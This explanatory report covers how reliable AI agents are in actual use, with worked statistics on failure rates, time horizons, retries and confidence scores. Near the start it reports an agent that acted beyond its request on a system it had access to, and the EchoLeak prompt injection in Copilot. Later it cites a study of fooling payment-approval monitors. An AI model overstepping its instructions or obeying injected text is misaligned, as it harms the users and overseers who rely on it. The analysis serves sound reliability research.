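Ezell and colleagues mention this case briefly. Their framework for analyzing such incidents has three kinds of cause, which can be applied here as follows:

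- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. The scaffold evidently ran commands without waiting for approval, since Shlegeris was no longer there to give it.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and surroundings. The request included no instruction to stop after connecting, the agent had enough access to alter the system, and nobody was watching.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The main one here was a decision to pursue goals beyond the request.

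The four kinds of cognitive error closely resemble the stages in IDHEAS. Ezell and colleagues use these error categories only to classify behavior and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

Most human technicians would have connected to the computer and reported back. The same situation may have been an error-forcing context for the agent. Its scaffold would keep running the model's commands and returning the results until the model produced a final answer. The agent's broad access made unnecessary steps dangerous, and the user, who had the last chance to intervene, was away.

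As with the Replit incident, this case alone can't show how likely the error was. To find out, a tester could copy the computer into a virtual machine, repeat the request a thousand times, and then rerun the test with an explicit stopping point, with restricted access, and with both. If adding the stopping point cut the failure rate from 20% to nearly zero, the open-ended request would be the main cause. If the rate hardly changed, the tester would have to look for another cause.

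Such a reconstruction requires the exact model version, its settings, the scaffold's code and a full log of inputs and actions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents keep these records and give them to investigators when an incident is serious enough. Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, so they rarely contain these records. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data, so a failure of their agents may be impossible to reconstruct.

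Ezell and colleagues' main case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Security researchers found that hidden instructions in an incoming message could make Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The software did not filter out the message or block the harmful output. Without Copilot's logs, outsiders can't tell whether it mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognized that the user hadn't written it and followed it anyway.

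An ATHEANA analyst also has to estimate how often an error-forcing context arises. Maintenance records can show how often a gauge is faulty. For EchoLeak, the frequency depends on how many attackers know about the flaw and how many messages they send, so a context that never appeared in a million ordinary emails could become common within a day.

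## Estimating the failure rate in actual use

A tester who has measured an agent's failure rate under each condition still doesn't know how often it will fail at work, because that also depends on how often each condition comes up. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the tasks and conditions a system meets in use, with their frequencies. The failure rate in use is the average of the separate rates, weighted by this profile:

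**failure rate in use = sum over conditions of (frequency of the condition × failure rate in it)**

### One system, two failure rates

Suppose two offices use the insurance agent from the earlier example, and tests have put its failure rate at 15% for long files with contradictory instructions. One office handles mostly household claims and the other mostly commercial disputes:

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of household claims | Share of commercial claims |
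|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| Long file | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| Contradictory instructions | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| Both | 15% | 1% | 30% |
| **Failure rate in use** | | **1.4%** | **6.6%** |

A benchmark with equal numbers of all four kinds of claim would show a failure rate of 6%, which is close to the commercial office's rate but more than four times the household office's. The two offices would also need different fixes, because about two thirds of the commercial office's failures come from files with both problems, while about two thirds of the household office's come from ordinary claims.

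*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that reliability is a property of a system and its users together. Users bring different tasks and disagree about what counts as a failure. If a support assistant hands a difficult billing question to a person, one company may consider that a failure while another may want it. Anyone who claims a system is reliable therefore has to specify the users, the unit of work (such as one conversation) and the outcomes that count as failures.

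The idea that a program's reliability depends on where it is used is much older than language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another.

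A provider could publish the failure rate for each condition and let customers apply their own profiles, but this works only if a condition means the same thing everywhere. A "long file" might have 50 pages in one office and 500 in another, and then the 3% applies to neither. Littlewood and Strigini thought that nobody could yet use tests from one environment to predict reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. Zhao proposes also modeling the variation within each condition, including the wordings and formats people actually use. He cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. How much such a result matters to a user depends on how often the bad formats turn up in their work.

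Records of past use are the obvious source for a profile, but privacy rules may restrict access to them, and rare tasks may hardly appear in them. Where the frequencies are uncertain, a range is better than a single figure because it shows the uncertainty. If the commercial office knows only that 20% to 40% of its files have both problems, and adjusts the share of ordinary claims to match, its failure rate is between 5.2% and 8.0%.

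### Testing to find faults and testing to accept a system

Developers who test to find faults deliberately choose hard or suspicious cases, because they want to fix what breaks. A buyer deciding whether to accept a system needs to know how well it will perform in ordinary use, so each kind of case should count in proportion to how often it occurs there. Zhao compares the first kind of testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly, and the second to the driving test.

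Benchmarks that select questions because models get them wrong, as the Google test did, are closer to the lessons. They are good for finding weaknesses, but their scores don't measure how often a model fails for any group of users.

A count of faults can be just as misleading. In 1984 E. N. Adams published figures for nine large IBM software products, sorting their faults by how long each would take to cause a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces the table. In every product, 31% to 34% of the faults were in the rarest class, where each fault would show up about once in 5,000 years of use. Faults that would each show up at least once every five years made up only 1.9% of the first product's total, but multiplying the number of faults in each class by their rate shows that they would cause about two thirds of its failures. The rarest class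 would cause less than 1%, so a team could remove hundreds of those faults and customers would see almost as many failures as before.

A fault that shows up once every 5,000 years at one installation would show up about twice a year across 10,000 installations, so a vendor may have good reason to fix a fault that any single customer could ignore.

A language model's failures also need to be weighted by how often users trigger them, even though the model has no list of separate faults to remove. Finding 500 prompts that fool a model is little help in estimating its failure rate until someone works out how often users send similar prompts. Attackers are an exception, as Zhao notes, because they choose their inputs to suit the defenses, so past frequencies don't predict what they will do next.

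One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester corrects for the difference in frequencies. In a random sample of 5,000 household claims, only about 50 would have both problems. The tester could instead run 1,250 claims of each of the four kinds, learn much more about the difficult ones, and then weight the four measured failure rates by how often each kind occurs among household claims. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of claim that the test left out.

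### Forecasting a run without failures

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which Zhao co-wrote, builds the operational profile into HIP-LLM, a statistical method that measures reliability over a stated number of future tasks drawn from the profile. If the failure rate in use is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The household office would have a 50% chance of completing its next 50 claims without a failure, and the commercial office would have a 3% chance.

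In practice p is unknown, so HIP-LLM is Bayesian: it starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of p seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. In the simplest model of this type, every value is equally plausible at the start. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m tasks will also succeed is then

**(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

After 100 clean tasks, for example, the chance of another 100 is 101/201, or about 50%.

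HIP-LLM extends this model by using partial pooling between related kinds of work, such as basic programming and data science in Python, before weighting the results by the profile.

It also uses a range of priors instead of one, because experts rarely agree on a single prior, and reports the resulting range of estimates. Suppose a model passes 9 of 10 tasks, and the assessors' priors are equivalent to adding between one and three imaginary successes and between one and three imaginary failures. The estimated success rate then ranges from 71% to 86%. After 900 passes in 1,000 tasks, the range shrinks to between 89.7% and 89.9%, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

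The paper's most useful experiment changes only the mix of tasks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on a harder one. If the harder test makes up 10% of the work, GPT-4o fails about 13% of the time, but if it makes up 90%, the failure rate is about 41%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change only raises the failure rate from 11% to 15%. The two models would therefore look almost equally good to users with mostly easier questions, but very different to users with mostly harder ones.

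These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as measurements of the models. The 55.2% is odd, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same test. The paper's forecasts also don't fit its data. Its accuracies and task weights imply that GPT-4o would succeed on about 68% of all tasks, the lowest rate of the four models. Yet the forecast gives every model an 80% to 87% chance of succeeding on the next task and ranks GPT-4o second. The paper also lacked records of real use, so it uses the sizes of four public datasets as the profile.

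HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so the paper warns against applying it to agents whose earlier actions affect later tasks. Zhao's broader proposal has a similar gap, since it is designed for language model services and leaves a full treatment of agents to later work. Zhao also has not yet tested the whole scheme against real deployments.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

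A buyer who wants to show only that the failure rate is below some limit can use much simpler arithmetic. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the failure rate at which a test this clean would happen only one time in twenty. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for small p is very nearly

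**95% upper bound = 3 / n**

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test has to be more than half as long again to support the same claim:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The tester has to set the number of trials and the number of permitted failures in advance. Extending the test after each failure until the system passes raises the chance of approving a bad system above 5%.

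A system must also fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials, a system that fails once in 2,000 has half the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 74% chance.

When some failures are acceptable, the upper bound on the failure rate should be compared with the acceptable limit, rather than the observed rate. Zhao gives an invented example in which a company will accept a billing assistant only if the upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. In the test, 1.8% of conversations have serious failures, with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant yet. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. The assistant may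 well be good enough. If the share of failures stayed the same, the company would need more than twice as many conversations to show that.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are far stricter than the last row of that table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examine aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

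Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t hours without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. An observer who wants a 50:50 chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

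They also asked whether other evidence could fill the gap, and found that each kind helps only a little:

- **A good record:** If a development method has succeeded on all of its last n projects, the estimated chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is only 90%.
- **Backup versions:** Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two together are less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.
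- **Mathematical proof:** A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

When a test is short, confidence in a very low failure rate comes almost entirely from what the assessor believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers had to admit that nobody could demonstrate such reliability before use, but they did not conclude that the reliability requirements were unreasonable.

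AI agents escape part of this problem. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. An AI agent that handles insurance claims qualifies, but flight controls don't, because they handle ten or more inputs a second. If a claim takes five minutes and a tester can run 1,000 copies of the agent at once, 300,000 claims take 25 hours, but someone then has to judge all the results correctly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that, for software in general, as computing gets cheaper, confidence depends less on the number of tests and more on whether the test equipment and the grading are trustworthy. They also reject the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as 1 in 10,000, because what a test can show depends on the system and the budget.

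### What makes an estimate wrong

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Suppose a company tests its billing assistant on 3,000 conversations, ten from each of 300 customers, and sees no failures. If the ten conversations from one customer always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same account record, the company has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.1%. An outage, a faulty document or a memory of earlier chats can also link conversations. The tester should draw cases from many customers and days and clear the system's memory between them. Zhao also recommends recording which cases share a customer, an incident or a version of the documents, so that the analysis can allow for any remaining links.

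Graders make two kinds of mistake, and each distorts the estimate differently. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the true upper bound after a clean test, from 3/n to 6/n. A grader that wrongly fails good work can swamp a low rate. If the system fails once in 1,000 trials and the grader rejects 1% of good results, the measured failure rate is about 1.1%, and ten of every eleven reported failures are false. The correction is

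**true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)**

To use it, the tester needs both of the grader's error rates, so experts have to check a sample that includes results the grader passed. Agreement between two AI graders can't replace this check, because both may have the same bias. Real failures may be too rare in the sample to estimate the miss rate well, so the tester can also plant known failures and count how many the grader catches.

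The profile can change while the system stays the same. If the household office takes over the commercial office's work, its failure rate will climb from 1.4% toward 6.6%. An office that records what kind each claim is can put the new frequencies into the formula, and needs new tests only for kinds of claim that the old tests didn't cover.

A model update is harder to deal with, because it can change every failure rate at once. Littlewood explains that even in ordinary software, most repairs improve a program, but a bad one can make it worse by any amount, and the program's earlier record can't be used to predict this. For critical systems, he conservatively advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the trials since the repair. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take another 3,000 trials without a failure after every update. The Qwen model's lower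 success on some banking tasks after further training suggests that AI models carry the same risk.

Few companies will repeat a full acceptance test for every small change. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests, with a review date and a written list of the changes that require a new test. The list should cover the model, its instructions, the documents it uses, the software around it and the grader, because a new grader can change the measured rate even when the service has not changed. The customer also needs a fixed model version or notice of updates, since the list is of little use if the provider can replace the model without telling anyone.

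Monitoring can catch a large drop in reliability quickly, but not a small one. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, a company that checks 200 conversations a week has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in the first week.

Repeated retesting makes it more likely that an unreliable system will pass by luck. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-trial test without failing. If a developer tests twenty successive versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions failed the test before the one on offer passed.

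## How failures accumulate over long tasks and repeated attempts

The household office had a 50% chance of completing its next 50 claims without a failure. The same arithmetic applies within a single task. If a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of the others, then

**probability that every step is right = p^N**

If an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, and failures are independent, its chance of completing the whole task falls below one half at 69 steps. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

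The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their errors or for one error leading to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Those turns all followed from the same early mistakes, but the formula would count them as 81 separate chances to go wrong. The agent could have rescued the run by checking who had received the message.

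### How much recovery matters

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* allows for recovery by giving a run three possible states. A correct run has no uncorrected error. A contaminated run contains an error that the agent could still fix. A failed run is beyond repair. At each step:

- a correct run becomes contaminated with probability q
- a contaminated run becomes correct again with probability r, or fails for good with probability b

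The paper's example sets q at 3% and b at 5%. These are illustrative values, not measurements. The equations then give the following results after 100 steps:

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Run has not failed | Run is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 31% | 23% |
| 10% | 44% | 36% |
| 25% | 64% | 58% |
| 50% | 77% | 73% |

If a contaminated run has a chance r of recovering and a chance b of failing at each step, the chance that it eventually fails is b / (r + b). Without recovery, failure is certain. With r at 25%, the chance is one in six, so the long-run failure rate drops from 3% per step to about 0.5%, even though the agent makes errors just as often. Halving the error rate without any recovery would keep 31% of runs from failing, about the same as leaving the error rate unchanged and adding a 5% chance of recovery.

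Nobody has a good estimate of r for real agents. The same paper examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Claude, an AI model, to classify the errors. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but relied on the same false belief, so the agent soon got stuck again. These figures can't be converted into a recovery rate because the sample includes only failed runs, and most runs in which the agents recovered would have succeeded.

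### Whether errors cause more errors

Hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures, so the two would be correlated even if early errors didn't make later failure more likely. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of early errors from that of task difficulty. They tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. When an action fails, the attempt and the error message stay in the history that the model reads before its next decision. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions in the history, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed attempts and their error messages made up at least 40% of it.

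That comparison shows only an association. For a causal test, the researchers stopped runs a quarter or halfway through and inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house. The agent then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. In other copies of the run, they inserted neutral text of the same length:

| Text added to the history | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
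|---|---|---|---|
| Failed actions and error messages | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −5.7 to −6.0 | −8.2 to −8.8 |
| Neutral text | −0.9 to −2.3 points | −3.0 to −3.8 | −5.6 to −5.9 |

Failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text did. This difference was no larger for three failures than for one, so the further drop in success as failures accumulate seems to come mainly from the added length. The effect is much smaller than the 33-point gap in the uncontrolled comparison, much of which probably reflects harder tasks and runs that were already going badly. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps for larger models, such as 80.5% against 33.3% for GPT-5.1 in ALFWorld, but did not repeat the causal test on those models.

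*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another experiment, by Sinha and colleagues, in which inserting wrong earlier answers lowered a model's later accuracy. This also supports the claim that early errors cause later ones. The paper reports that an older coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That difference doesn't support the causal claim, because difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time.

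The evidence on departures from the usual way of solving a task is harder to classify. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed three runs by each of 22 models on each of 108 tasks that required tools such as calendars and databases. In 22.5% of the model-and-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Lee defined the usual way of solving a task as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by related models. Within the mixed pairs, successful runs overlapped with this set more than failed runs did, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a call to a tool outside the set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

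The link Lee found between leaving the path and failing is better read as a well-controlled association, although Lee describes it as causal and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* accepts this. The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks as explanations, but Lee did not make any agent leave the path. A misleading search result partway through a run could both lead an agent to try other tools and cause it to fail. Part of the 22.7 points may also come from repetition, since an agent that switches to another tool often calls it several times in a row.

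The paths of successful and failed runs didn't detectably differ during the first half, which Lee takes as evidence of gradual drift. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the early errors in the 95 failed runs, because an agent can form a false belief early that affects its choice of tools only later. Lee also estimates that if the third of runs furthest from the usual path were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. This estimate comes from existing runs, and a live trial would test both whether restarting helps and whether drift causes failure.

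### METR's time horizons

Steps are hard to count consistently, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons refer to human working time, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

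Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's summary that the best public models in early 2026 had time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success but 1.5 hours at 80%. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

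The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons of individual models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and the human completion times for many of the long ones were guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

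Horizons in ordinary work may be much shorter than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from other benchmark scores, with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they have clear instructions and results that a program can check.

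### Why there is no 99% horizon

A user who needs 99% reliability can't read it off either published horizon. METR's curve has the form

**probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

where t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Because two numbers determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, as METR (2026) points out. Improving a model's results on very hard tasks can even lower its 80% horizon by making the fitted curve flatter.

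With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, β is 2/3, and the curve reaches 99% at a task length of 44 seconds. That length depends heavily on the ratio between the two horizons, which Metavert puts at roughly four to ten across models. If the 50% horizon stays at 12 hours, a ratio of four gives a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes, and a ratio of ten gives 21 seconds.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the short tasks had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the others, but its current length can't be worked out from its growth rate alone.

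Even a well-measured 99% horizon would be an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Ord's constant-hazard account

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. A hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given success so far. If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and

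**probability of success = 0.5^(t / half-life)**

This is the p^N formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. It fits METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The formula also fixes the ratios between horizons at different levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon 1/69 of it.

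Later results fit this poorly. The 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent, but METR's figures give ratios of four to ten. The choice of formula therefore makes a large difference to the 99% horizon:

| Method | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, from the 50% horizon of 12 hours | 10 minutes |
| Constant hazard, from the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| METR's curve, from both horizons | 44 seconds |

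*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a more direct problem for the assumption of a constant hazard. It uses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas under a constant hazard a 30-minute task would offer ten times as many chances to fail as a 3-minute one. The paper concludes that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

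Each task might still have a constant hazard, as in Ord's account, but the hazard could be higher for some tasks than for others. Average success would then fall quickly at first, as the agent fails at the high-hazard tasks, and more slowly afterwards. This would produce a ratio above 3.1, and it is consistent with GPT-5 always solving some tasks and never solving others. A user would then need to measure the agent on the particular kind of task before applying the half-life formula.

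### When retrying helps

If an agent fails at random, trying again should raise the chance of at least one success, which is what pass@k measures. But somebody or something must recognize the success, and the failed attempt must do no harm.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and keeps trying until a checker accepts the result. The checker accepts every right result and a share a of the wrong ones. Then

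**share of accepted results that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × a)**

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a checker accepts every correct result and half of the wrong ones, about 95% of the accepted results are correct. More retries can't raise that share, because the process stops at the first result the checker accepts.

A retry can also repeat an action that has already taken effect. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell from the missing reply whether the payment failed. If this happens with 100 payments and 60 of them went through, retrying all 100 would complete the 40 missing payments and pay 60 suppliers twice. Before retrying, the agent should look up each payment in the bank's records.

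*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two 2026 benchmarks that measure this problem. In UndoBench, a simple retry after a lost confirmation repeated the external action in 53% of trials. In 56% to 74% of LIMBO episodes, leading models duplicated a change that was still in progress or had reached them twice. Ordinary software avoids duplicates by attaching an identifier to each request so the receiving system can recognize a repeat. Adding one to every change cut LIMBO's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. An agent may word its second request differently, so the identifier has to be tied to the intended change, not calculated from the request's wording.

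A retry in the same session also leaves the failed attempt in the agent's history, which lowered success in the ALFWorld experiment. Starting again from a clean state avoids this, but may not remove the cause of the failure. The study of 95 failed runs classified 35 as fixable by restoring the agent to the point just before its error. It attributed 56 to the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would fail the same way again. That figure may overstate how many failures would recur, because an agent that chose its own plan might choose a different one next time.

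### Dependence between a worker and a checker

If a worker makes an error once in a hundred times and a checker misses one error in a hundred, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect one uncaught error in 10,000. This holds only if the checker is no more likely to slip when the worker has. THERP, the human reliability method from the 1980s, adjusts for such dependence with five levels. Analysts choose a level by considering, for example, how close together in time and place the two people work. If N is the checker's ordinary error rate, the chance that the checker also fails after the worker has failed is:

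| Dependence | Formula | Result for N = 1% | Uncaught errors if the worker also errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Each of the three middle formulas is a weighted average of N and certain failure. At low dependence, for example, the checker is certain to repeat the error in one case out of twenty and has the ordinary error rate, N, in the other nineteen. A more accurate checker therefore helps little. At moderate dependence, cutting N from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of a repeated failure only from 15.1% to 14.4%. Making the checker more independent would lower it much more.

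The weights of one twentieth, one seventh and one half are conventions for people. They made analysts too pessimistic about recovery in the Halden simulator study, and nothing shows that they fit AI. Testers can measure dependence directly in AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that the chance of two checks both missing an error is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. Testers should therefore run the second check on those errors, since its overall accuracy could be high even if it missed nearly all of them.

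### Why copies of one model fail together

Two copies of a model have the same parameters and training, and usually the same instructions and documents. If they differ only in random sampling, a second copy can correct an error caused by sampling but not one that the model makes every time.

Kelly and colleagues' repeated tests of elementary questions show how large the overlap can be. Their figures for single tries and for four wrong answers in a row give the chance that, if one copy fails a question, three more copies would all fail it too:

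| Model | One copy fails | Four copies all fail | Three more fail if one has |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |

All four copies of GPT-6.2 Astra failed on the same question about once in 48 questions. If their failures were independent, this would happen about once in four million.

Voting among copies can't correct repeatable failures either. A majority vote among three copies of agent B, which succeeds at every task nine times in ten, would cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. The same vote would leave agent A's failure rate at 10%, because every copy always fails the same ten tasks in a hundred.

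Voting can work very well when errors are mostly random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, split a task into small pieces, checked each for errors and took votes among several answers. By the p^N formula, a system needs an error rate below about one in 1.4 million per step to have an even chance of getting a million steps right. Few office tasks can be divided into such small, separate pieces.

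A checker based on a different model may still share some failures with the model it checks, as in Kelly and colleagues' test. Even models with different weaknesses will fail together if they rely on the same false information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a 2026 study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

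Separate routes for information also help when agents work as a team. In another experiment the paper cites, researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while teams without a hierarchy completed 53% because correct information could still reach the agents by another route.

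## Whether anyone notices the failure

Halving the chance that a failure goes unnoticed reduces expected harm as much as halving the failure rate. The system can warn of a failure by reporting low confidence in work it got wrong, or a person can find the failure by checking the result.

### Confidence scores

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model by asking it for a percentage, by using the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, or by running the task several times and counting how often the results agree. Comparing runs helps expose random failures, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will appear completely confident.

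The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both calibration (whether confidence matches the actual success rate) and discrimination (how often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, with ties counted as half). It compares each confidence score with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

**Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²**

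A perfect score is 0. Suppose three systems each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly:

| System | Confidence scores | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% for every answer | Perfect | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| D | 100% for 80 answers, all right; 50% for 20 answers, half of them right | Perfect | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| E | 60% for the 90 right answers; 50% for the 10 wrong ones | Poor | 1.00 | 0.17 |

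System C gives every answer the same confidence, so its scores can't help anyone find the ten wrong answers. System D is equally well calibrated, but its user knows that all ten wrong answers are among the twenty with 50% confidence. System E has the worst Brier score because its confidence in right answers is far too low, yet it exposes failures best of the three. Its developer could fix the calibration by checking how often answers at each confidence level are right and relabeling them to match. Relabeling would not help with C, because its answers would still all have the same label.

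A low Brier score may also reflect a high success rate. A system that succeeds with probability p and always reports p as its confidence has a Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for C and about 0.01 for a system that is right 99% of the time, though neither can identify its errors. Testers should therefore compare a system's Brier score with p(1 − p). The agents in the Princeton study had low discrimination scores, so they resemble C more than D.

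### Abstention

A system abstains when it declines a task, or passes it to a person, because its confidence is too low. A stricter threshold means fewer errors but more work for people. Suppose a calibrated system attempts 1,000 tasks, with 99% confidence in 500 of them, 95% in 200, 85% in 200 and 45% in 100:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Tasks attempted | Errors | Error rate | Tasks passed to a person |
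|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 85% | 900 | 45 | 5% | 100 |
| 95% | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | 300 |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 45% to 85% gives people about two extra tasks for each error it prevents, while raising it from 95% to 99% gives them twenty. A threshold would be useless with system C, because the system would attempt either every task or none.

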